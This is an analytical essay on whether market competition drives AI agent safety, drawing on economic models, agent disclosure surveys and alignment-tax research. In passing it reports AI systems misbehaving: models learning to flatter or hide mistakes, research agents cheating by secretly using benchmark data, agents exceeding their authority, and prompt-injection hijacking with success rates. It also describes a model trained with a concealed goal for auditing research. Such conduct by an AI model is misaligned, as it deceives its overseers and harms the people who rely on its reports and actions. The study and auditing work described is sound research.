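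Another of Amodei's examples fits the racing argument better. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic delayed its first Claude model by roughly six months, shortly before ChatGPT appeared, because it was unsure of the model's safety and did not want to start a race. By his account, the delay had "real commercial consequences". The example shows that a developer can choose caution, but here caution hurt the business instead of helping it. In February 2026, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported Amodei as saying that Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure".

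A reputation for safety may help a developer recruit even when customers are indifferent to it. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* credits Anthropic with "perfect alignment between talent and mission and business". Its researchers can build very powerful systems while seeing themselves as the people who take the dangers seriously. Many of them came from OpenAI. Stratechery is wary of this alignment because the policies that Anthropic justifies by safety so often suit its business.

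It gives two examples from the 2026 release of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including that of businesses whose data it had promised not to keep, and said this would help it stop people from bypassing the model's safeguards. It also planned to make the model less useful for work on frontier language models without telling the user, but then dropped the secrecy and said it would openly pass such requests to an older model. Both measures might reduce danger to the world, but a customer who wants privacy and honest work would have found the product less trustworthy. Developers that compete on safety therefore do not always give buyers what they mean by trust.

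### Safety work that pays for itself

Other supporters of this position, who rely less on a virtuous leader, point out that some safety work earns back its cost within a year. They call such work an alignment windfall, the opposite of an alignment tax. Their standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give answers that people prefer. This makes models less likely to produce harmful answers and also much more useful, so developers would want it even if they cared nothing for safety. Another example is a research assistant that breaks a question into small steps, each of which can be inspected. Its users get answers they can defend, and people can supervise its steps more easily.

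Startups look hard for profitable ideas, but they can choose only among the ones they know about. A researcher who discovers and publicises a windfall can therefore change what companies build without changing what they care about. However, a company that finds a windfall has a reason to keep it secret. Windfalls also do not cover every precaution. People who make this argument still count some precautions as taxes, including work to stop an AI system from acquiring power and resources that its task does not require.

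A related argument compares alignment with clean energy. Solar panels cost about $100 a watt in the 1970s, but decades of research, public support and mass production cut the price to under 30 cents. Buyers with no interest in the climate could then choose solar power because it was cheap. On this view, early spending on alignment could turn a costly constraint into the cheapest way to build a product that works. The comparison is a better argument for public funding than for relying on competition, since public support helped to bring solar prices down. Trustworthiness is also harder for buyers to judge than solar output, because they have no instrument for it comparable to an electricity meter.

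Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that competition has already favoured trustworthy systems, because the pressure to release new models gave developers a strong incentive to build better tools for aligning them. Rinehart's main example is Petri, an automated auditor that tries to elicit deception, sabotage and other misconduct from a model in realistic scenarios. A separate judge model then scores the model's behaviour. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said of such auditors that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning that researchers can try one change after another and keep those that improve the score. Misalignment scores fell sharply during 2025, with progress at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

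This rests on an idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who held that people have to search for safety because they cannot know in advance which measures will provide it. Each correction adds knowledge that makes the next one easier. A developer that stops building for fear of the next step therefore gives up the knowledge it would need to make that step safe.

The record is consistent with Rinehart's thesis but does not establish it. Scores improved while companies competed, but they might have improved without competition, and Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether" even though it faced the same rivals. The thesis also depends on whether an automated score tracks how an agent behaves in use. Rinehart sees no guarantee that the trend will continue after the next large jump in capability.

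### How a reputation keeps a seller honest

A buyer often cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one before buying it. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, ask what keeps a seller honest if no court will enforce its promises. Suppose competition has pushed the price of a careful product down to the cost of making it. The seller can cut corners and keep the savings. It will lose its future customers, but it was making no profit on them, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and refuse to pay for more than the lowest quality. Careful products then disappear from the market, even if buyers would have paid what they cost to make.

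A price above cost gives a seller a reason to stay careful, because cheating would put its future profits at risk. The seller stays careful if those profits are worth more than the gain from cheating. The amount above cost is the reputation premium. Klein and Leffler quote an early example from Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than equally skilled workers because of the precious metals in their care. An agent that holds its owner's bank login is also trusted with something valuable.

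An example shows how large the premium has to be. Suppose an agent costs its developer 10 per period to supply with care and 6 without, and income one period from now is worth 0.95 times as much as income today. In each period there is a chance *d* that buyers discover a careless developer, after which its sales end. At a price *p*, a careful developer earns *p* − 10 in every period, which is worth (*p* − 10)/(1 − 0.95) in total. A careless one earns *p* − 6 but has to escape discovery each time, so its income is worth (*p* − 6)/(1 − 0.95(1 − *d*)). Care pays if

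(*p* − 10)/(1 − 0.95) ≥ (*p* − 6)/(1 − 0.95(1 − *d*)),

which simplifies to

*p* ≥ 10 + 0.21/*d*.

| Chance of discovery per period | Average time to discovery | Lowest price at which care pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 period | 10.2 |
| 0.1 | 10 periods | 12.1 |
| 0.01 | 100 periods | 31 |

If carelessness is always discovered immediately, a premium of about 2% is enough to keep the developer honest. If the chance of discovery is one in a hundred, the price must be three times the cost. A buyer who could get a careless agent for 6 would then have to pay 25 more for care that costs the developer only 4. Many buyers would refuse, and they would be right to distrust any developer that promised care for 12.

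Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the same relationship and gives safety features as an example of a quality that is hard to detect even after purchase. In the model, a newcomer has to sell at the price of the lowest quality until buyers learn that its product is better. In the example, a careful newcomer would lose 4 per period, for ten periods on average if *d* is 0.1, and its later premium would only repay that loss. This early loss favours large companies with money to spare over careful startups.

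How much a developer values future sales matters as much as the chance of discovery. If it expects a rival or a free download to overtake it soon, it might value next period's income at only 0.8 of today's. The price needed at *d* = 0.1 then rises from 12.1 to 20. Fast competition can therefore weaken the incentive from reputation, because a good name is worth less to a company that may not be in the market for long.

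Price competition, including from sellers of cheap open-weight models, can also erode the premium that buyers pay for trust. In Klein and Leffler's account, the premium can survive because buyers who understand the problem distrust a price that is too low. Sellers instead compete by spending on things that would lose their value if the company lost its reputation, such as advertising and other investments with no resale value. Expensive advertising can therefore be a sign that a seller plans to stay honest, even if the advertisement contains no information.

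Their basic model makes other assumptions that favour reputation. When one buyer discovers a cheat, every buyer hears about it by the next period and leaves, and the company cannot return under a new name. If only half the customers left in the example above, the premium would have to double. Buyers must also know whom to blame, since otherwise the loss falls on the whole industry and no single seller has much reason to be careful. This is a problem when several companies are behind an agent. A furniture shop whose agent insults a customer may not know whether the fault lies in HubSpot's template or OpenAI's model. However, Klein and Leffler note that news spreads more easily about a large seller, because a buyer's friends are more likely to have bought from it too, and most agents depend on a few very large developers.

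### When deployers pay for accidents

A deployer that puts its own name on an agent has a more direct reason to care whether it is trustworthy. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a market in which one company provides an AI model to several deployers, which build it into competing products. In the paper's example, travel agencies use a chatbot for customer service, and an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives a traveller wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider loses nothing directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

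The provider first decides how much to invest in safety and then negotiates a fee with each deployer. Each deployer can add safety training of its own, for instance on its private data, before they all compete for customers. A deployer's cost per unit of output is

*c* = *a* + *b*/(*k* + *n*^ρ)^β.

Here *k* is the deployer's investment and *n* is the provider's. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, expresses how well the provider's general training carries over to the deployer's particular task. Investment cannot reduce *a*. It can reduce the accident costs represented by *b*, and β determines how quickly they fall. The deployer's most profitable investment is

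*k** = max(0, *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ), where *k*ₘ = (β*bA*/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

In this formula λ is the price of a unit of safety training, and *A* is the profit a deployer loses when its unit cost rises by 1. Each deployer aims for a total safety level of *k*ₘ and adds whatever safety the provider has not already supplied. This target rises with the cost of accidents and falls with the price of training.

Competition works through *A*. A deployer with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more and take customers from its rivals. A cartel that chose safety spending to maximise everyone's joint profit would see no benefit in that, because one member's gain is another's loss. With *m* deployers, and a number γ between 0 and 1 for how easily customers can substitute one product for another, rivals aim for a safety level that exceeds the cartel's by a factor of

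((2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ))^(1/(1+β)).

With five deployers, γ = 0.8 and β = 1, this is the square root of 4.4/1.2, or about 1.9. The table shows the formulas' results for other numbers of deployers, with the target of two rivals set to 1.

| Deployers | Target of each rival | Target under a cartel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.24 | 2.6 |

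Competing companies always aim for more safety than the same number of companies acting as a cartel, and the ratio grows with the number of companies. But each company aims for less safety when there are ten rivals than when there are two, because it sells less and has fewer accidents to prevent, while a given amount of safety training costs the same. The same model therefore shows competition promoting safety when rivals are compared with a cartel, but can support the opposite conclusion when markets with more and fewer rivals are compared.

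The provider may also invest too little in safety because it bargains with each deployer separately. Its work makes the model safer for all of them, but it receives only part of what that safety is worth to them. Together the deployers would pay for more, but separate negotiations don't bring this about. For example, suppose deployers pay a flat subscription, the two sides have equal bargaining power, and ρ is one half. As long as the deployers are still adding training of their own, the provider invests a quarter of what would maximise joint profits.

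In that situation the agents are no less safe, because each deployer makes up the difference. But the deployers repeat work that the provider could have done once. With many deployers, the provider may invest so much that the deployers add nothing. Any further shortfall then makes the agents less safe.

Tsoy finds that strong competition can push deployers to spend more on safety than is best for the market as a whole. With the five deployers above, the target is about 9% too high. However, the main measure of welfare counts only companies' profits and what consumers gain from their purchases, not the direct harm that accidents do to consumers. An extension adds that harm, and a fairly small amount of it reverses the result. If investment can prevent all of the harm and companies do not pay for it, the five deployers invest too little once the harm exceeds about 22% of their own preventable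 accident costs.

The model covers ordinary errors that become rarer with more training data, excludes catastrophic risks, and assumes that extra safety training never makes a product less useful. Its most important limit is that the competition is between deployers. When Tsoy allows several providers, their rivalry lowers the fees they can charge but leaves investment in safety unchanged. A deployer that builds on an open-weight model generally ends up with less investment in safety, because no provider is investing on behalf of all its customers. Under the model, a travel agency therefore has good reason to want a safer chatbot than its competitors have, but the model does not show that competition between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would give them a similar reason to build one.

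## The case that the market builds only the safety buyers notice

A travel agency will pay for a chatbot that gives correct advice, because its customers complain when the advice is wrong. It has much less reason to pay for a chatbot that identifies itself honestly to the airline websites it visits. People who hold the third position expect this pattern everywhere. They think competition produces a safety property if its failure hurts the buyer, shows quickly and can be traced to the product at fault. If any of these conditions is missing, they expect developers to neglect the property, even while competing hard on other kinds of safety.

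If that is right, stronger competition could make agents more careful with their owners' passwords and no more careful with anyone else's.

### Three tests of a safety property

The argument comes from the economics of product safety. As *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains, market forces push companies to make products safe, but the push is weaker when customers cannot learn how often a product fails or how much damage its failures do, and when the failures hurt people who are not customers. A company that misjudges the safety of its own product will also spend too little on safety, even if customers would gladly pay for more. Bengio and colleagues reason similarly about AI when they warn about harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

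A simple calculation shows how the three conditions combine. Suppose a failure does $10,000 of harm. The buyer bears a share *b* of it, discovers it in time to change supplier with probability *q*, and blames the right developer with probability *t*. The harm that comes back to the developer through an unhappy customer is then, on average,

$10,000 × *b* × *q* × *t*.

The result is $7,290 if all three numbers are 0.9, but only $1,250 if they are all 0.5. If any of them is zero, the developer feels nothing, however high the other two are.

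Delay matters even when the buyer eventually suffers the harm. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that economic theory predicts too little spending on prevention when consequences arrive long after the decision, though it calls the empirical evidence scarce. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that common evaluation methods still assume failures are local and immediately obvious. But an agent with a memory could save a malicious instruction and act on it a month later, when its owner no longer knows where the instruction came from.

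### How measured work crowds out the rest

The argument so far implies only that the market doesn't help hidden properties. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, give a reason to expect that it harms them. They studied an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers will spend more time on test material and less on encouraging curiosity. A stronger reward for measured work can then make the overall result worse, and a flat salary may work better.

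A developer can face the same choice. Suppose it has 100 safety engineers and assigns *x* of them to visible safety and *y* to hidden safety. Its benefit is *a*√*x* + *b*√*y*, where *a* is how much buyers reward visible work and *b* is how much the developer values hidden work for its own reasons. The best division satisfies

*x*/*y* = (*a*/*b*)².

If *a* and *b* are equal, 50 engineers work on visible safety and 50 on hidden safety. If *a* then doubles because buyers start comparing a published safety score, 80 engineers work on the first and 20 on the second. The developer cares about hidden safety as much as before, but fewer than half as many engineers now work on it.

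This result depends on the number of engineers being fixed. If the developer could hire as many as it liked at the same wage, it would add people to the visible work without taking any from the hidden work. Experienced safety researchers and computing power are scarce, so some crowding out is plausible, at least for a while. Visible work can also improve hidden safety when the same work serves both purposes. For example, a permission system that stops an agent from deleting its owner's files can also stop it from emailing strangers.

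A school board can decide to stop paying for test scores, but thousands of separate buyers can't easily agree to ignore a published score.

### Whether solving visible problems can do harm

Wei Dai (2025) draws a related distinction in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it, which makes them unlikely to release or permit a system until the problem is solved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so they may go ahead without a solution. Dai considers AI that helps terrorists on demand a legible problem for most AI companies. In *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, Dai's examples of problems that remain largely illegible include whether AI systems can reason competently about philosophy.

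Dai concludes that work on legible problems can have negative value, because it brings forward the release of systems whose illegible problems remain. Suppose a company will release a system once it has solved the visible problems, which takes 12 months, and the hidden ones take 24. The public is exposed to the hidden problems for 12 months. If extra researchers solve the visible problems in six months, the exposure grows to 18 months. If they make the hidden problems visible instead, the company waits 24 months and the public is not exposed to them. Dai therefore considers making a problem legible almost as good as solving it.

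This argument assumes that companies wait to release until they have solved the visible problems. If the company in the example will release after 10 months regardless, solving those problems early spares the public two months of them and leaves the exposure to hidden problems unchanged at 14 months. Several people who replied to Dai doubt that leaders do wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had called itself "MechaHitler". Another thought it very unlikely that Anthropic would delay a model because the document describing its intended character was mediocre, and so argued that improving the document makes the model safer without bringing its release forward. Dai responds by restricting the argument to problems that would delay a release, so it covers far less safety work than the original did.

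Other replies accept that companies wait to deploy until visible problems are solved, but still defend working on those problems. Researchers may need to solve a visible problem to gain the skills for a hidden one, an argument Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Visible problems are also easier to make progress on, because researchers can run an experiment, see what went wrong and try again. Dai responds to the first point by asking whether there are even more hidden problems that would be safer to work on.

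John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, worries instead that fixing visible problems often makes hidden ones worse. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A person who rates answers can reward only what looks good, so a model may learn to hide its mistakes or to flatter. This objection is harder to dismiss than Dai's because it doesn't depend on anyone's release schedule.

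Dai's argument concerns leaders and officials, but buyers of agents can produce a similar effect. Suppose again that a task is worth $10 and costs $6 to check. Without checks, the agent's visible mistakes would cost the buyer $10 a task on average, so the buyer pays an employee to check and keeps $4. The employee also happens to catch problems that would have done $5 of harm per task to outsiders. The developer then cuts the cost of visible mistakes to $2, so the buyer stops checking. The buyer now keeps $8 a task but outsiders lose $5, so the total gain falls from $4 to $3 even though the agent has improved.

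### Predictions for the six properties

The table applies the three tests to the six safety properties. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

| Property | Does failure hurt the buyer? | Does it show quickly? | Can the buyer trace it? | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Yes | Usually | Usually | Steady improvement |
| Honesty | Sometimes | Seldom | With difficulty | Fewer checkable errors, but neglect of flattery and disguise |
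| Resistance to hijacking | Yes | Only if someone exposes it | Partly | Investment after public attacks |
| Staying within permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes, with good logs | Strong supply, above all for businesses |
| Restraint toward outsiders | Seldom | Not to the buyer | Only if the agent identifies itself | Neglect |
| Accepting correction | Yes | A missing stop button does, subtle resistance does not | Partly | Stop buttons, but little beyond them |

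The position would be in trouble if developers neglected a property that passes all three tests, or invested heavily in one that fails them.

### What developers have built

The case for the market is strongest on keeping agents within their permissions, and the products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued mostly support it. Command-line coding agents ask for confirmation before they edit files or run commands. Four of the five browser agents ask before risky steps such as logging in or paying. Business products tend to restrict agents more tightly. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, limits an agent through the permissions of its tools and the roles of its users, and requires approval for its actions by default, though a customer can set it to run in the background without approval.

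Buyers may get less protection than they expect. Salesforce, Zapier and OpenAI's AgentKit generally offer safeguards as optional modules that the customer has to assemble. Seven of the 13 business products had documentation for setting up such safeguards but none for a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits the damage an agent can do. Nine of the 30 agents had no documented safeguards.

Good records would help a buyer trace a failure. Ten of the 30 agents showed detailed traces of their actions and reasoning, and six more gave summaries of the reasoning. For many business agents, however, Staufer and colleagues could not tell from public documents whether a customer can monitor individual runs. A log is also of limited use if nobody can follow it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers explain an agent's plans and choice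 of tools in terms reviewers can understand, rather than just list its actions. It also calls for those explanations to be accessible to affected outsiders, who on the present argument have no purchasing power to demand them.

Resistance to hijacking became a selling point in 2025, after researchers had shown attacks on several products. When Anthropic announced a trial of its agent for the Chrome browser that August, it reported that 23.6% of staged attacks succeeded without its new defences and 11.2% with them. Its willingness to advertise that one attack in nine still worked suggests that it expected customers to care about the subject. In November it promoted Claude Opus 4.5 as harder to trick with prompt injection than any other leading model, citing a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Such numbers depend on which attacks the tester chooses, and a real attacker will look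 for others. Competition on this property was also far from general, as only seven of the 30 agents in the index had documented defences against prompt injection.

Developers have treated outsiders more or less as this position predicts. Sixteen of the 30 agents had no clear statement of how they handle websites' access rules or the puzzles sites use to block automated visitors. Only seven had published, stable technical details that websites could use to recognise them. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites, reported that Perplexity was using undeclared crawlers with generic signatures to get around blocks.

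OpenAI's signed requests are an exception, but there may be a commercial reason for them. A website that recognises an agent can choose to let it in. If the website suspects that an agent is disguised, it may block it, and then the agent's owner can't finish the task. Buyers therefore have a reason to care about a problem that affects outsiders when those outsiders can block the agent.

Honesty shows the same split between what buyers notice and what they don't. Most developers had no documented practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI, and the business platforms generally leave that duty to their customers. Flattery is harder to classify, because the buyer may enjoy it. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, named competition as a major cause of systems that tell users whatever keeps them talking, which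 would mean that competition encourages flattery rather than merely failing to prevent it.

Two results fit the predictions badly. Buyers notice unreliable agents quickly, yet Rabanser and colleagues found that overall reliability rose much less than accuracy did. Reliability may be hard to engineer even when buyers demand it. The steep fall in rule-breaking fits the theory better. The second poor fit is in stop controls. Twenty of the 30 agents had documented ones, but three of the four that ran autonomously without any were business products, from HubSpot, IBM and n8n. On some business platforms, a customer can't stop one agent without stopping all of them. Customers may not think about stop controls until they need them.

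### What developers disclose

Developers publish much less about safety than about the rest of their products. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents. They found nothing for 17% of entries overall and 56% of entries about safety. For 25 agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about testing by outsiders.

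A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a system and what it found. Only four products had one that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. An agent's tools, memory and permissions create dangers that testing the model alone can miss. According to the AI Agent Index website, among the 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, only these four disclosed tests of the agent itself.

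This evidence is limited. Only nine of the 30 agents came with published scores on capability benchmarks, so most developers were not publishing test results of either kind. Developers also had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments, so some of the missing tests may have been run but not published.

Safety information was missing most often for business agents, at 66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat assistants. Yet all but five of the 30 agents had documented compliance with some recognised standard, such as SOC 2, under which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. HubSpot reports several certifications and says that an outside firm tried to break into Breeze, but publishes neither the method nor the results. Sellers seem to have provided the information that buyers request. Corporate purchasing departments know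 how to ask for a certificate, but they seldom have a standard question about whether the agent deceives people.

### What company researchers study

The position also implies that companies will choose research topics with a commercial return. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each topic, they asked whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The table shows eight of their eleven topics.

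| Topic | Papers | Commercial incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback | 31 | Strong: more helpful and less offensive products |
| Interpretability, or understanding a model's inner workings | 19 | Indirect: hiring, and possible rules on explaining decisions |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile input | 10 | Strong: allows use in riskier work |
| Tests for dangerous properties | 9 | Regulation and reputation |
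| Honesty | 3 | Good: more dependable output |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Weak: fixes could limit useful autonomy |
| Models made to misbehave for study | 1 | Weak: bad publicity and legal risk |
| Dangers from several AI systems interacting | 0 | Mixed: useful cooperation, but unclear blame |

The top and bottom rows fit the position well. Delaney and colleagues explain the bottom row with nearly the same reason that underlies the tracing test. If one company's system fails, everyone knows whom to hold responsible, but if several systems interact badly, nobody may know. The count of zero understates the work, though, because their search missed related research that DeepMind had published.

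The amount of interpretability research is harder to explain by what buyers notice. It was the second most common topic, although few customers see such research or would understand it. Anthropic wrote most of the papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that its values and history may be the reason. It is also hard to explain why honesty, which has clear commercial uses, produced only three papers. Some of the most valuable work may be missing from the count, because companies have reason to keep it from rivals and attackers.

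*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample and a broader definition of safety. It compared five AI companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. Across all research on generative AI, the universities produced 2.3 papers for every one from the companies. The ratio was only 1.2 to 1 for false statements and coding errors, which customers often run into, but 6.6 to 1 for misinformation, spam and phishing, which mostly hurt other people. The companies therefore produced a larger share of the research that protects customers than of the research that protects everybody else. The comparison is suggestive at best, because it relies on keyword searches and small numbers, including only eight company papers on misinformation.

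Other results in the same study count against the position. Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-stakes uses and risks such as medicine, finance, persuasion, copyright or coding errors. A hospital would notice an agent that got a dose wrong, yet the companies produced nine papers on medical uses. Most company safety research concerned aligning and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but also a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of present harm, which they regard as a distortion. If they are right about its influence, buyers alone do not decide which safety work gets done.

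### Safety that few buyers ask for

The prediction fails most clearly on catastrophic misuse. Hardly anyone chooses an office assistant because it refuses to help build a biological weapon. The victims would mostly be outsiders, the harm might come years later, and investigators might never connect it to a particular model. For all three reasons, the prediction implies that developers should neglect the problem. Yet Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing such weapons. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks that year. OpenAI also tested ChatGPT Agent for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers.

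Research on deception is a second exception. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to gain little from studying deliberately misaligned models. Such work can alarm the public, encourage regulation and expose a company to more negligence claims, because it shows that the company knew about the danger. But in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and challenged four teams of researchers to discover it. Three succeeded. The automated auditor Petri is another example. Buyers may eventually benefit from this work, but probably few asked for it.

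One explanation is that some developers mean what they say about their mission. All three companies in Delaney and colleagues' sample were founded partly to reduce large-scale risks from AI. This would help explain why companies that sell to the same customers behave so differently. Claude Code was the only product with information on all eight safety topics in the index, while the agents from Moonshot and Manus had information on one. Size, nationality and legal advice could also affect what these companies publish. Delaney and colleagues warn that larger financial stakes may make any of them more driven by profit.

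A more commercial explanation is recruitment. Interpretability papers mean little to customers, but they impress the technical experts whom every developer is trying to hire, so competition for staff can reward safety work even if it brings in no sales. That incentive should favour research that experts admire, which may not be the research that protects a website owner from a badly behaved agent.

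Regulation explains only part of the early record. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations of some general-purpose models, but it entered into force in August 2024, after the last paper in Delaney and colleagues' sample. Companies may have been preparing for it. They also have a reason to design evaluations before a regulator does, since they can make their own tests convenient or easy to pass. Bengio and colleagues describe most risk management as still voluntary in early 2026.

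The remaining explanation is long-run self-interest. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* argued that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", after the 1979 accident at an American nuclear power plant, because of the public and regulatory backlash. Everyone would notice such a disaster, including people who had bought nothing. But the backlash would hit the whole industry, so each developer has reason to leave some of the prevention to its rivals. Another expert in the survey expected competition to push companies into releasing models even when they understand internally that outsized harm is probable.

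None of these explanations is enough by itself, and the evidence does not clearly separate them. Together they suggest that the position is too narrow because it considers only what buyers notice. Employees can leave, governments can restrict a product, and founders can spend money on what worries them. All three groups are concerned about catastrophic misuse. No group with comparable influence protects the owner of a small website that agents keep visiting in disguise, and for that kind of harm, the prediction that the market builds only the safety buyers notice still looks right.

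## Whether trustworthiness costs capability

The race models assume that a developer must move more slowly to make its system safer. People who point to alignment windfalls reply that some safety work benefits the developer enough to make up for its drawbacks. Both can be right, because the alignment tax has four parts: an agent may do its tasks worse, cost more to build and run, reach the market later, or have less freedom to act without asking. A safeguard can raise one part and lower another. For instance, replacing human approvals with an automated check uses more computing power but interrupts customers less.

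### Lost performance

*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax on performance as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A drop from 80% to 77% is a tax of 3 points. If the score rises, the tax is negative and researchers call it a bonus.

Early results depended on the size of the model. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested models with and without a prompt meant to make them helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt worsened the performance of small models but improved that of models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) saw the same pattern after training on human ratings, with "severe" losses in performance for small models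 and some gains for large ones. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that models lost more of their other abilities as further training raised their ratings. Averaging a model's parameters from before and after the training reduced the loss.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that about half of safety benchmarks, including tests of truthfulness, closely track general capability, so a developer that cares only about capability would still raise those scores. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was only weakly related to capability. More capable models were more prone to flattery and had more knowledge useful for making weapons. These correlations compare different models, so they don't show how much capability one developer would lose by making its own model safer.

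Evidence from 2026 suggests that the loss of capability depends heavily on the training method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports only a marginal effect on general capability from adding synthetic text about AI behaviour to a model's initial training data. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) traces part of the usual loss to teaching a model to copy whole safe answers, which disturbs its reasoning throughout even though only a few words decide whether an answer is safe. Training that concentrates on those words does less damage. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 open models, the three safest were all reasoning models, but two of them came from OpenAI, so OpenAI's safety training may explain the result just as well as reasoning does.

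Training agents to resist attacks can reduce their capability much more than ordinary tests reveal. One defence against hijacking is to train a model on pairs of harmless and hostile inputs. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that models trained this way failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of harmless multi-step tasks, compared with 3% for the baseline, before they had read any outside content that could have contained an attack. The models had learned surface patterns instead of what an attack means, and the problem did not show up in tests that ask for a single reply.

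Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that developers are trying to make agents safe with a method suited to chatbots. A chatbot does harm through its words, so it can learn which words to withhold. But whether an agent may delete a record depends on whose record it is and what the owner has authorised. Li and Zhao therefore recommend least privilege, under which software outside the model gives the agent only the access its task requires. They also say that nobody can build safe action into the model itself.

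That last claim looks too strong for hijacking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, tried 72 attacks ten times each in July. With permission checks switched off and no added safeguards, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, compared with 19% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models were among the most capable on sale, so strong resistance evidently doesn't require a severely limited agent. Anthropic commissioned the test, but the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model, which should not have favoured Claude. Li and Zhao's claim is better supported for permissions, since they report that even leading models exceed their authority in ordinary use.

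### Money and delay

Safety research is getting cheaper where researchers can measure the results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, including deception, flattery and obedience to instructions hidden in the input. Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model on a single chip, and used the score to plan its next attempt. The best methods reduced all ten failures and beat the original model on tests the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

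An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher would cost $1,200 for eight hours. On the seven problems for which experienced researchers had submitted ideas, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

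Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's scores on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. Small losses could still pass that check, and it included no multi-step work with tools, where *The Autonomy Tax* found the damage. About 2.4% of the agents' runs involved cheating, such as secretly using data from the benchmark, so monitoring is an added cost.

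The savings may not extend to problems without a good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could look convincing but contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice. A developer would then be confident that its system was safe without good reason. That risk is greatest for the illegible problems that Dai worries about.

Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, used to take experts years but has also become faster. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the work took a few weeks. It showed that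 239 test programs built from the libraries would finish without a crash or memory error on any input under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of computer. A separate program checked every proof.

The libraries may have other bugs, because a proof covers only what its specification describes. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and under which assumptions. No such proof covers what a language model will do. But the permission software that Li and Zhao recommend is ordinary code, so easier proofs could reduce the work of making it dependable.

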